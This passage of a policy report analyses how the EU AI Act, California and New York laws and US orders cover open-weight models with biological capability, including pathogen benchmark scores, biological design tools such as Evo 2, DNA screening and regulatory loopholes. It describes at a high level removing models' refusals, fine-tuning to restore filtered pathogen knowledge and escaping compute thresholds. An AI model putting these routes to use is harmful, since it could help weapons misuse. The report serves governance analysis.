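| Beam (2026) | 23.4 billion | 23.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, plus reinforcement learning | Uncertain | No |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | Perhaps 90 billion | Perhaps 24 trillion | 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Probably | Probably not |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Yes | No |

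### Why does the same compute buy more ability over time?

A fixed threshold works less well because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of training.

Better data is one way to reduce the compute needed to train a model. Reflection found that standard filters for web text would have discarded 80 to 88 percent of the scientific, mathematical and programming text it had collected from the web. It kept that material, and scientific text made up about 24 percent of Beam's training data. Reflection judged such changes by how much compute its old method would have needed to reach the same result, and treated gains below 5 percent as noise. Twenty separate gains of 5 percent would multiply to a factor of about 2.7, so a developer could match an older 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP model with about 3.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

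Distillation saves more compute, because the student model learns from the teacher's finished answers and doesn't repeat the teacher's training. Reinforcement learning adds to a model's compute, but it can also improve performance on subjects the training didn't cover. Beam's score on a web-research test rose from 50.1 to 57.9 during a long stretch of training that included no web searching.

Users can also make a model more capable after training by letting it reason for longer or giving it tools, and no training threshold counts these gains. *BioStudyBench* (2026) tested eight models on 25 tasks based on biomedical studies published after the models' training data ended. The smallest open model, Qwen3.8 27B, passed 24 percent of the tasks from memory and 56 percent when it could analyse the data with tools. With data and tools, the open models passed 70 percent on average, compared with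 89 percent for the closed ones. The tasks are ordinary research tasks, so the results measure general skill in biology rather than the ability to help with weapons.

### How much biology do open models know?

Reflection's report compares Beam with 12 other open-weight models on four written tests. In three of them, each question lists four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect one, so guessing rarely works. The fourth, World-Class Biology, requires written answers, which three AI models grade by majority vote. Reflection ran every test three times, without tools.

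| Test | Subject | Questions | Human reference | Beam | Best open model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Routine laboratory knowledge | 200 | 33% | 48.5% | Kimi K3, 59.3% |
| World-Class Biology | Research problems | 96 | 14% | 37.9% | Kimi K3, 47.9% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting virus experiments | 107 | 21.1% | 52% | GLM-5.2, 56.4% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Work with pathogens of weapons concern | 100 | 31% | 61% | Beam, 61% |

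The human reference scores come from biologists, who on at least two of the tests answered only questions in their own field. The virology scores aren't comparable with older ones because Reflection used only the text questions from a newer version of the test. The original had 322 questions and included images, according to *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026).

All 13 models scored at least 48.3 percent on the pathogen test, which is at least 17 points above the human reference. One of them was GPT-OSS-120B, a 2025 model with about 5 billion active weights, trained well below the EU threshold. Beam's first place is much less meaningful, because the margin of error with 100 questions is nearly ten points either way and the top five models were within one point of each other.

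The tests provide much less evidence about whether a model could help someone make a real weapon. Reflection points out that the virology test leaves out explicitly hazardous material and doesn't measure success in a laboratory or how much a model improves someone's work. Experts who answer a fifth of the virology questions correctly still run virology experiments for a living, so much of their ability must come from practical skill or from what they can look up. Someone with a model's answers would still need materials, equipment and practice. However, three of the tests count a refusal as a wrong answer, so they may understate how much a user could learn from a model after removing its refusals.

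Reflection rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", meaning that Beam doesn't materially expand the threats compared with similar open-weight models. That is a reasonable judgement of marginal risk, since people could already download models with almost the same scores. But the baseline for comparison rises with each release, as it would have under SB 1047, so many small increases in risk could add up to a large one that no single assessment would show.

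Government testers at CAISI have measured how far open models trail closed ones. They give models the same questions, estimate each model's ability from which ones it answers correctly, and can then look for an older American model with similar ability. In April 2026, CAISI found DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June, had overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which had come out six months earlier.

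The gap was narrower in science. On a test of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 percent, against 90.9 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 also answered more of CAISI's sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail, but that test didn't measure whether the answers were correct.

Evidence on smaller models is thinner, partly because these laws don't require developers to collect it. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a test in which the developers of the Swiss Apertus models removed the models' refusals and asked for recipes for mass-casualty weapons. None of the recipes was complete enough to follow at home, and none added anything to what was already on the web. The developers didn't test for biological weapons, reasoning that an attacker at home would lack the specialised equipment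 and that such tests were "not a primary concern" for a medium-sized model. Equipment is a real obstacle for such an attacker, but not for a graduate student with access to a university laboratory.

### Does any law count the teacher's compute?

Under the EU counting rules described earlier, the company with the 8-billion-weight model excludes the compute used to train the teacher but includes the compute used to generate the training text, unless that text is public. If a teacher with 100 billion active weights generated all 1 trillion tokens, this would add 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 10<sup>12</sup>, or 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. That is about four times the compute used to train the student, but the total is a fortieth of the systemic-risk threshold.

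The student may not count as a general-purpose model. For this test, the guidelines include only compute that directly changes the model's own weights, which here is 4.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, below their rule-of-thumb threshold of 10<sup>23</sup>. The Commission can designate only general-purpose models, so it couldn't designate this one, however good it was at virology, unless the model was exceptionally versatile. The answer might differ if the company had started from another developer's trained weights.

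The 30-billion-weight model is plainly general-purpose, so the Commission could designate it. But the provider's extra duties would begin only when the Commission notified it, and unless that happened before release, people would already have copies of the model by then.

The rule on teacher models may also help larger developers. Reflection used its large reinforcement learning run to train a specialist version of Beam, trained another version for safety, and then taught the released model to imitate both. On a literal reading of the rule, Reflection could leave the whole run out of its compute count. That argument would fail if the released model began as a copy of the specialist, because developers must count the compute used to train any weights they start from. The Commission could also reject the argument under its general rule that all compute contributing to a model's capabilities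 counts.

California's SB 53 has no specific rule on the compute used to train a distilled model's teacher. In AGORA's copy of the text, the compute count includes the original training run and later changes that the developer makes to an existing model. A student model trained from scratch on a teacher's answers has its own training run, so the teacher's compute apparently doesn't count toward the student's total.

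New York's legislators tried to cover distillation. The New York State Senate's copy of the June 2025 RAISE Act text counted a model as a frontier model if its developer made it by "applying knowledge distillation" to a model above the main threshold and spent more than $5 million on computing for the distilled model. The text defined distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities".

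The clause would have covered few small or distilled open models with biological capability. At the price used earlier, $1 per 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, $5 million buys 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The 8-billion-weight model would cost about $48,000 and the 30-billion-weight model $2.7 million, so both would have fallen below the $5 million threshold. Even a $6 million distilled model would have brought duties only if its developer had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. The clause would mainly have stopped a large laboratory from releasing a smaller version of its own best model without following the Act's safety rules. A developer could also have argued that a student model as good as its teacher at virology, but worse at everything else, didn't have "similar or equivalent capabilities".

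The March 2026 amendment removed the clause and the $100 million cost test, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms. The amending text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), defines a frontier model by compute alone, as California does. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would address distillation only through its emergency orders, which could extend to later models distilled from a restricted one.

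SB 53 includes a finding that smaller companies' models may need later legislation, but the finding creates no duties. The Act encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller models, but this doesn't cover a company that has only ever trained small models, because it isn't a frontier developer. New York's amended act has no similar finding, though from 2028 its AI office must report each year on any changes it recommends.

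The revenue test leaves another gap. According to CAISI, GLM-5.2's developer, Z.ai, had revenue of $105 million in 2025, after doubling its revenue every year since 2022. At that pace, its revenue would pass $500 million in 2028. Even if Z.ai trained a model above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP next year, neither state's law would require it to publish a weapons assessment before January 2029.

### Would capability tests work better than compute thresholds?

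The main argument for compute thresholds is that developers can predict compute and outsiders can verify it. The European Commission adds that compute combines a model's size and the amount of training data in one number. Another argument is that if dangerous abilities appear first in the largest models, a law that makes their developers test and report gives governments some warning before smaller models catch up. On CAISI's figures for GLM-5.2, the warning would be about six months. That would help governments prepare, but of the laws in force, only the EU's would let them act on the smaller model itself.

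A threshold low enough to catch the 8-billion-weight model would also cover a huge number of harmless models and many small developers. It would have to be below 4.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, and developers typically use about twice that to train a model with only 1 billion weights.

In his veto message, Newsom criticised SB 1047 for ignoring small but dangerous models, which points towards testing what models can do. The Commission can already add benchmarks to the EU's systemic-risk test and, according to its guidelines, may also use them to decide which models are general-purpose. The June 2026 federal order shows how a capability test can work in practice, though only for hacking.

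For biology, a law based on test scores would first need a cutoff, which is hard to choose. If the law covered any model that beat the human reference on the pathogen test, it would cover all 13 in Reflection's comparison. A cutoff of 60.5 percent would cover Beam and GLM-5.2 but not Kimi K3, which scored 60 percent, and that difference is far too small to justify different legal treatment. Developers could also lower a model's score by training it to refuse, so testers would need a version without refusals. For its capability tests, CAISI had the closed models' outer filters switched off, but even it left the trained refusals in place. And a developer wouldn't know whether the law covered its model until it had paid for the training.

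Combining a compute threshold with a capability test would avoid some of these problems. A fairly low threshold, perhaps 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, could decide which developers must run a short standard test before release, and a high score could then trigger a fuller assessment. A test of a hundred written questions costs very little compared with a training run of that size, so the burden on small developers would be light. Under this rule, the Apertus developers would at least have had to publish a score for any model above the threshold. The rule would still miss the 8-billion-weight model, and any model that passed the test and became dangerous only after a user fine-tuned it on virology.

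## Do the laws reach openly released biological design tools?

None of the AI laws in force requires the developers of today's open biological design tools to assess weapons risk. These models use too little training compute to be covered by the California and New York laws, and they are probably too specialised to count as general-purpose under the EU's guidelines. The one US federal rule written for them, a reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110, ended when President Trump revoked the order. US policy now focuses on the companies that make physical DNA from digital designs.

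### What do the tools do?

A genome model learns to predict the next letter in a strand of DNA, much as a chatbot learns to predict the next word in a text. Once it has learned which sequences are common in nature, it can estimate whether a mutation is likely to harm a gene, or write new sequences that resemble natural ones. Protein models work similarly on the building blocks of proteins. About 13 percent of the models listed in Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* are for genetic modification. A smaller group predicts the properties of pathogens, such as how easily a virus spreads.

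Evo 2 is probably the best-known open genome model. The Arc Institute, a non-profit laboratory in California, released it with Nvidia and several universities in February 2025. The larger version has 40 billion weights, and its developers trained it on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from a wide range of organisms. The usual estimate of training compute, 6 FLOP per weight per letter, gives 6 × 4 × 10<sup>10</sup> × 9.3 × 10<sup>12</sup>, or about 2.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Arc published the weights, code and training data under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use.

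The start-up EvolutionaryScale released its protein model ESM3 more cautiously in June 2024. It trained the largest version on data from 2.78 billion natural proteins, using about 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and kept that version on its own servers. It published only a small version, with 1.4 billion weights, under a non-commercial licence.

Researchers use biological design tools to look for drugs and vaccines, but RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* warns that people could engineer pathogens that evade immunity by misusing tools that design proteins or predict viral mutations. In 2025 researchers at Arc and Stanford University used Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of roughly 300 designs worked in the laboratory.

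### At which step does a genome model drop out?

| Law or order | Why it doesn't cover Evo 2 | Argument for inclusion |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the final RAISE Act | About 2% of the compute threshold | None at this size |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Same compute threshold; training cost of perhaps $2.2 million, against a minimum of $100 million | None at this size, but the bill had no generality test |
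| EU AI Act | Generates neither language nor images or video | Recital 98 and the guidelines' exception for unusually general models |
| Order 14409 | Tests only for hacking ability | None |
| FRONTIER Act (pending) | Same compute threshold as SB 53 | None at this size |
| Order 14110 (revoked) | It would have: Evo 2 used 22 times the compute in its biological threshold | Not needed |

Evo 2 was trained with too little compute for SB 53 to cover it, so a court would not need to decide whether it is a foundation model. That question would arise for a genome model trained with about 45 times as much compute. Evo 2 seems to meet two parts of the definition in the State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), since its training data include species from bacteria to humans and biologists can adapt it to many tasks. Epoch AI puts Evo 2 and ESM3 in the same general-purpose category as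 the leading chatbots. But Evo 2 produces only DNA sequences and predictions about them, so its developer would have a good argument that its output lacks the generality the Act also requires.

California's yearly review of the Act's definitions might not settle this. The Department of Technology can recommend changes to the definitions of "frontier model" and the two categories of developer, but "foundation model" is not on its list. A lower threshold for biological models would therefore help only if those models already counted as foundation models. The legislature's finding about dangerous models from smaller companies also covers only foundation models.

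The classification also affects developers of large chatbots. Under SB 53, they can cite a genome model's outputs as public information only if the genome model isn't a foundation model.

SB 53 may still apply when a frontier chatbot operates a biological tool. The Act excludes harm from a frontier model combined with other software only if the frontier model did not materially contribute to the harm. A chatbot that chose a tool, ran it and explained the results to a novice would probably have contributed. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body, reports that AI agents can already handle the first steps of selecting and running several such tools.

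In the EU, Evo 2 exceeds the 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP figure in the guidelines' rule of thumb, but it does not produce the type of output the rule requires. It looks similar to the specialised weather models that the European Commission considers out of scope. The Act might exclude Evo 2 before those criteria apply, because it does not cover models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. However, Arc's licence also lets companies build products on the model, which makes it harder to argue that Evo 2 is solely for research.

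There is a reasonable argument for including Evo 2. Under Recital 98, a model counts as general if it has at least a billion weights and was trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision, which means learning from raw data without human labels. Evo 2 fits that description, and it might also qualify under the guidelines' exception for unusually versatile models.

Including Evo 2 would change little, though. The model is below 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so Arc would have no duty to assess weapons risk unless the Commission designated it, which is unlikely for a model that can't hold a conversation. Because Evo 2 is open source, it would probably also be exempt from the documentation duties. Arc would then only need a copyright policy and a summary of training data it has already published.

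### What happened to the 10<sup>23</sup> threshold?

Order 14110 set a separate reporting threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, as Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* explains. This threshold was a thousandth of the general one and applied regardless of whether a model was general-purpose or could help develop weapons.

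The threshold ended when the order was rescinded in January 2025, about a month before Arc released Evo 2. Peppin and colleagues (2025) list it among the rescinded provisions, and later orders did not restore it.

The 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP threshold suited these models much better than 10<sup>26</sup>, but it would still have missed many of them. Training compute for the smaller version of Evo 2, with 7 billion weights and 2.4 trillion letters of training data, works out to almost exactly 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. The open version of ESM3 is far below the threshold, since a model with 1.4 billion weights would need about 12 trillion training tokens to reach it. The largest ESM3, which EvolutionaryScale did not publish, was well above it, so the order's reporting duty would have applied to the closed version and not the open one.

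Lowering the threshold further would not fix the underlying problem, which is that compute seems to be a poor guide to what a biological model can do. Epoch AI has found that the top protein language models use about ten times as much compute as specialised tools. Yet the specialised tools are sometimes better. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security group, cites a comparison in which they beat general DNA models at predicting how active a gene will be, though fine-tuning may close that gap. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety*, an August 2026 forum post, adds that larger biological models show only modest or inconsistent gains, and that experts suspect they are limited more by data than by compute.

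If data matter most, the law could cover models based on their training data. *AI and biosecurity* (2024) proposed covering biological models trained with very large amounts of compute, for example above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and smaller ones trained on especially sensitive data that are not widely available. A compute threshold that high would exempt every model described here, but the data test could cover a small model trained on data from restricted pathogen experiments without imposing requirements on a laboratory that studies crop genes.

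### How many tools are open, and how risky are they?

Villalobos and Atanasov described a catalogue of more than 360 biological models in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*. Epoch AI now lists more than a thousand, according to *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety*. Better cataloguing probably explains part of the increase, since Villalobos and Atanasov found that development had slowed after 2021.

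Only 3 percent of 375 surveyed biological tools have any safeguards, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large group of outside experts.

The best-known risk ratings come from RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. They assessed 57 state-of-the-art tools for dangerous capabilities and potential misuse, and RAND reports that 13 were rated "Red", meaning high concern. About 60 percent of the Red tools were fully open, according to the International AI Safety Report. The 57 leading tools are not a representative sample of a thousand tools.

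RAND is now building an observatory to keep the ratings current. It relies on reviews of published literature, so a rating reflects what researchers have reported about a tool. The August forum post notes that a catalogue can record a model's size and whether its weights are public or its developer reports safeguards, but not necessarily what the model enables. Its authors know of little published work that measures this directly.

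### Do developers' own precautions last?

The main voluntary precaution for open models is to leave dangerous data out of training. Arc trained Evo 2 without data on viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants, and found that the model then performed poorly on human viruses. EvolutionaryScale removed sequences of viruses and of listed dangerous pathogens and toxins from the training data for the open ESM3 model.

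Fine-tuning can partly undo this precaution. For *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Evo 2 on sequences from viruses that infect humans. The model got better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen. It also gained a slight ability to recognise coronavirus mutations that evade immunity, scoring 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

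*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei et al., 2025) also found that fine-tuning could quickly restore excluded knowledge in some cases, and that some relevant signals were present before any fine-tuning. Neither study tested whether the recovered ability would help anyone make a working virus, a much harder task.

One possible explanation is common ancestry. Related organisms share much of their biology, so a model may learn something about one group from data on another. Restricting a few datasets could reduce risk with little disruption to other research if the dangerous abilities come mainly from pathogen data, but it would achieve much less if models can learn those abilities from distant relatives of pathogens. The August forum post treats this as an open question.

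Developers can also control who uses a tool. NTI's *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* discusses "managed access", which ranges from nearly open release to a closed service for approved users. EvolutionaryScale used a version of this approach for its largest model. But the Frontier Model Forum warns that general AI systems may increasingly help people build an approximate version of a restricted tool from published papers and open software, or restore abilities that the tool's developer filtered out.

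### Controls on DNA orders

A biological design can't cause harm until someone makes it, so governments have focused on the suppliers of synthetic DNA. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) grew out of Executive Order 14110 and encouraged suppliers to screen the orders they receive. On November 5, 2026, the White House replaced it with a stricter policy.

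NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains the new rules. Anyone who receives federal life-sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must:

- check every order of 50 or more DNA letters with a screening tool that NIST has verified
- verify customers and report flagged orders
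- keep records for at least eight years

Benchtop machines must not run any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, except during limited offline use. A grant recipient that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be ineligible for further funding for up to five years. The policy, which does not bind private buyers, takes full effect in October 2027.

The duties fall on suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on developers of design tools, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). A separate White House policy from July restricts dangerous pathogen experiments, including experiments that begin with a computer-generated design. It does not prohibit purely computational research, such as building a model that could design a new pathogen, unless a country or other entity of concern is involved.

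AI also makes screening harder. The Congressional Research Service cites NIST's warning that current tools might not detect some new sequences of concern. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) found this weakness in existing software, but updated versions caught most of the AI-designed sequences that were most likely to be dangerous.

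The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), from Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, would extend mandatory screening to private buyers. The Commerce Department would write the rules, auditors would test suppliers at random, and a company that broke the rules could owe up to $750,000. The bill puts no duty on model developers, but it would have NIST study models that predict a sequence's function, so that screeners could recognise dangerous DNA that doesn't resemble anything on their lists.

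Mandatory screening has broad support. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed a June letter calling for it, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). A House bill with similar aims, H.R. 10197, reached committee on August 31 (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10197 (119th)*, 2026). A narrower bill on screening standards passed the House in July (BillTrack50, *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*, 2025). NTI hopes the next Congress will merge the two main bills early in its term.

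The EU Biotech Act, which the European Commission proposed in December 2025, would also require suppliers to screen orders and customers. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that US rules could spread further than diplomacy would take them, because foreign suppliers want American customers.

### Which bills did OpenAI endorse?

In September 2026 OpenAI backed three bipartisan bills that it said would help prevent AI from accelerating the threat of biological weapons. Reuters' *OpenAI soutient les projets de loi présentés au Congrès américain concernant l'IA* (2026) identifies them as the Web of Biological Data Act, the AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act and the SCALE Biology Act. The bills concern biological data and measurement much more than weapons.

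The U.S. Senate's *Web of Biological Data Act of 2026* would spend about $500 million over five years on a national collection of biological data for AI research. It includes some controls on sensitive data, with tiered access and limits on adversarial countries. But it would make powerful biological models easier to train, and the bill has no rules on publishing them.

The second bill would have NIST set standards for biological data, according to *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Ensure American Leadership in AI and Biotech* (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2026). The third would create a NIST research programme on measurement in engineering biology, according to *Bipartisan Bill Intends to Advance U.S. Leadership in Biotechnology* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026). Better measurement could help testers judge whether a model is dangerous, though the sponsors emphasise American competitiveness.

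OpenAI also supported the FRONTIER Act's requirement that leading AI companies use independent evaluators. This requirement would not affect Evo 2, which is far below the bill's compute threshold. In California, OpenAI endorsed AB 1864, a bill on screening safeguards against AI-enabled biological threats. Newsom had not signed the bill when The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reported the endorsement.

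### Do these tools need more regulation?

The first argument against regulating biological design tools is about who can use them. Evo 2 takes DNA sequences and returns more sequences or scores, so someone who downloads it without training in biology would struggle to ask it a useful question. An expert who can use it well may already know other ways to do harm.

Laboratory work is a further obstacle. The Congressional Research Service notes that someone must make and test an AI-generated design to learn whether it works. About 95 percent of the designs in the Arc and Stanford experiment failed, even though skilled researchers had chosen a simple and well-studied kind of virus. Peppin and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the available research did not show an immediate risk from biological tools, but they criticised much of that research as speculative or immature.

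Regulation would also burden researchers. Many developers are university groups with no compliance staff, and other scientists need the weights to check and extend the developers' work. Even voluntary safeguards can hinder research. In interviews for NTI's spring survey, researchers complained that the safeguards on commercial AI agents often restrict legitimate biology.

The argument about expert users is the most likely to weaken, because AI agents can increasingly supply the expertise. The need for laboratory work should last longer, and it is a good reason to prioritise mandatory DNA screening. But screening depends on recognising a dangerous sequence or a suspicious buyer, and neither check is certain to stop a trained scientist who orders a new design through a respectable institution. For the few models trained on restricted pathogen data, requiring an outside evaluation before the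 developer publishes the weights would be reasonable. The data's custodians could make that a condition of access without a new AI law.

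## Who is responsible when an open model is modified, hosted by others or released from abroad?

The laws leave most of the responsibility with the company that originally trained the model. Someone who modifies a downloaded copy usually takes on duties only if they train it further on a very large scale, and a website takes on no duties just by hosting the weights. The laws also cover foreign developers, but regulators would struggle to enforce them against a company that does no business in their territory.

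| Who | EU AI Act | SB 53 and final RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Company that cheaply fine-tunes a downloaded model | Normally no duties as a model provider | Probably none |
| Company whose modification uses more than a third of the original compute | Provider of the modified version | Unclear, unless its own compute exceeds 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
| Repository that hosts the weights | No duties as a model provider | None for hosting |
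| Cloud company that offers a model already on the market | No duties as a model provider | None, but unclear if it is a frontier developer itself |
| Foreign developer | Same as an EU developer, plus a representative in some cases | Same as an American developer, if a court has jurisdiction |

### When does a modifier become responsible?

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the new version only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

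The 30-billion-weight model used as an example earlier took 2.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens, so the one-third threshold is 9 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Fine-tuning it on a billion tokens of virology would take 6 × 3 × 10<sup>10</sup> × 10<sup>9</sup>, or 1.8 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP. That is one 5,000th of the threshold and would cost about $180 at the earlier price of $1 per 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP. To reach the threshold, a firm would need about 5 trillion tokens and $900,000.

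The threshold is relative because training on the same data takes more compute for a larger model. The Commission also reasons that the original provider of a model with systemic risk can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. By implication, the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller modifications. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the threshold.

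If a modifier doesn't know how much compute the original developer used and can't estimate it, the threshold becomes a third of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10<sup>23</sup> for any other. For the 30-billion-weight model, the ordinary threshold is 27 times this fallback, so modifiers benefit when the original developer publishes its compute.

A developer who modifies a model and becomes a provider has to document only their own changes and the data used for them. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modified one is presumed to have it too, and the developer must notify the European Commission and assess the risks, including CBRN risks. To become a provider by modifying Llama 3.1 405B, a developer would need about 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP of further training, costing about $13 million.

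The $180 virology model shows the weakness of the rule, because neither developer may have to assess weapons risk. The original developer has no such duty because the base model is below the systemic-risk line. The modifier has no duties as a provider unless the fine-tuning significantly changed the model's capabilities, which the Commission could argue since the one-third figure is only indicative.

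A larger modification can also leave nobody responsible. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and another adds 2 × 10<sup>24</sup>. A single company that did all the training, a total of 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, would have to assess CBRN risk. But the second company used less than a third of the original compute, so under the rule of thumb it isn't a provider, and the first company's own model used too little compute to require the assessment.

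The wording of California's SB 53 creates a similar problem. Its compute count includes later changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". This works well when the same company trains and modifies the model, but it is less clear what happens if one company publishes a model trained with 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and another adds 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

The combined model probably counts as a frontier model. But the Act defines a frontier developer by the compute that "the person has used", and neither company has used more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. California could argue that the count expressly includes the original run, whoever paid for it, and that the Act requires courts to interpret it liberally. But then a hobbyist who spent a few hundred dollars fine-tuning a downloaded frontier model would also become a frontier developer. A court would probably prefer the narrower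 reading, since the legislature wanted to avoid burdening small companies. SB 1047 would have been clearer for modifiers because it set fixed thresholds of 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and $10 million.

A company that already counts as a frontier developer because of its own models must publish a transparency report before deploying a "substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", and the clause doesn't require the existing model to be the company's own.

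The original developer also keeps some responsibility. If it is a large frontier developer, its framework should cover foreseeable fine-tuning by others, because catastrophic risk includes foreseeable harm that releasing the model materially contributes to. Under the New York State Senate's final RAISE Act, the developer could still try to blame whoever modified the model.

### Do hosts and model-sharing platforms have duties?

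Under the EU guidelines, a company that uploads its model to someone else's repository remains the provider. Hugging Face therefore does not have to assess the weapons risk of the models people post there. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to deal with reports of illegal content, but model weights are probably not illegal merely because someone could misuse them.

Offering a model through a cloud service can place it on the EU market, but only if this is the first time it is supplied there. If a developer such as Moonshot has already published a model in the EU, a cloud company that later offers it there isn't the provider. A company that builds the model into a chatbot may have separate duties for AI systems, which depend largely on what the chatbot is for.

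SB 53 and the RAISE Act place their duties on frontier developers, and hosting a model doesn't make a company one. The acts are harder to apply to a cloud company that has also trained its own frontier model. Both require frontier developers to publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model, and a cloud company that offers customers another company's open frontier model literally "deploys" it. The cloud company could argue that the model isn't new because its original developer has already released it. The cloud company's safety framework would probably not have to cover the model, because a large developer's framework applies only to its own frontier models.

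Stout argues that firms providing access to models are often best placed to deal with misuse. There is a good case for giving them some duties, since a cloud host can restore some of the oversight that a developer gives up by publishing. A repository's operator can do less because it only sees who downloads a file, but it could at least slow a dangerous model's spread by removing it quickly.

### How does the EU reach developers abroad?

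Releases from abroad matter because the strongest open-weight models now mostly come from China. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the most capable. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16 and released its weights on July 27, and that independent measures place it within one generation of the American frontier. An analysis in Lawfare puts Chinese open-weight models at roughly 61 percent of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models. In late 2024, they had less than 2 percent of its traffic.

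The AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, including by posting weights for download, wherever the provider is based.

A provider outside the EU must normally appoint an authorised representative there before release. The representative checks that the provider has prepared its documentation, keeps a copy for the AI Office and answers the office's questions. If the representative believes the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the arrangement and tell the office.

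Open-source developers don't need a representative unless their model has systemic risk. Based on the earlier compute estimates, Moonshot probably didn't need one for Kimi K2 but probably does for Kimi K3.

The exemption saves small foreign developers some money, but it also leaves the AI Office without a local contact for companies that are already hard to reach. If the Commission later designated one of their models because of its biological capabilities, the Commission would first have to write to the company abroad.

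The EU's powers would work best against a developer with European customers or assets. Alibaba, for example, sells cloud services internationally and would have reason to avoid a fine or a ban, while a laboratory that only posts free weights has much less to lose.

### Can a licence keep a model out of the EU?

A developer can try to avoid the Act by refusing to license its model to Europeans. Under the guidelines, if a company outside the EU builds such a model into a product and sells the product in the EU, the model counts as placed on the EU market, and its original developer is normally the provider. But if the developer has excluded EU distribution and use "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use in products meant for the EU, the company selling the product becomes the provider instead.

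If a Toronto firm built an assistant for radiologists on an open-weight model whose licence bars all EU use, and sold the assistant to a hospital in Lyon, it would breach the licence and become responsible for a model it didn't train. It would have to summarise training data it has never seen and, if the model had systemic risk, assess whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

Meta's restrictions probably don't go that far. Its licences for the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2, and later for Llama 4, withheld rights from people and companies based in the EU, but made an exception for end users of products containing the models. That exception would make it hard to argue that Meta had clearly excluded the models from the EU market. If the Toronto firm had used one of them, Meta would probably still be the provider.

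Even a licence that completely excluded the EU would do little to reduce weapons risk, since a would-be attacker can ignore it. If nobody sells a product containing the model in the EU, there may be no provider for the Commission to pursue.

### How would California and New York reach a foreign developer?

SB 53 applies to any "person" who trains a frontier model and doesn't specify where that person must be. The RAISE Act requires a link to New York, but a copy of the model running on a computer in the state is apparently enough. New York's definition of a person ends with "any other nongovernmental organization", so a foreign state laboratory could argue that it isn't a person under the act.

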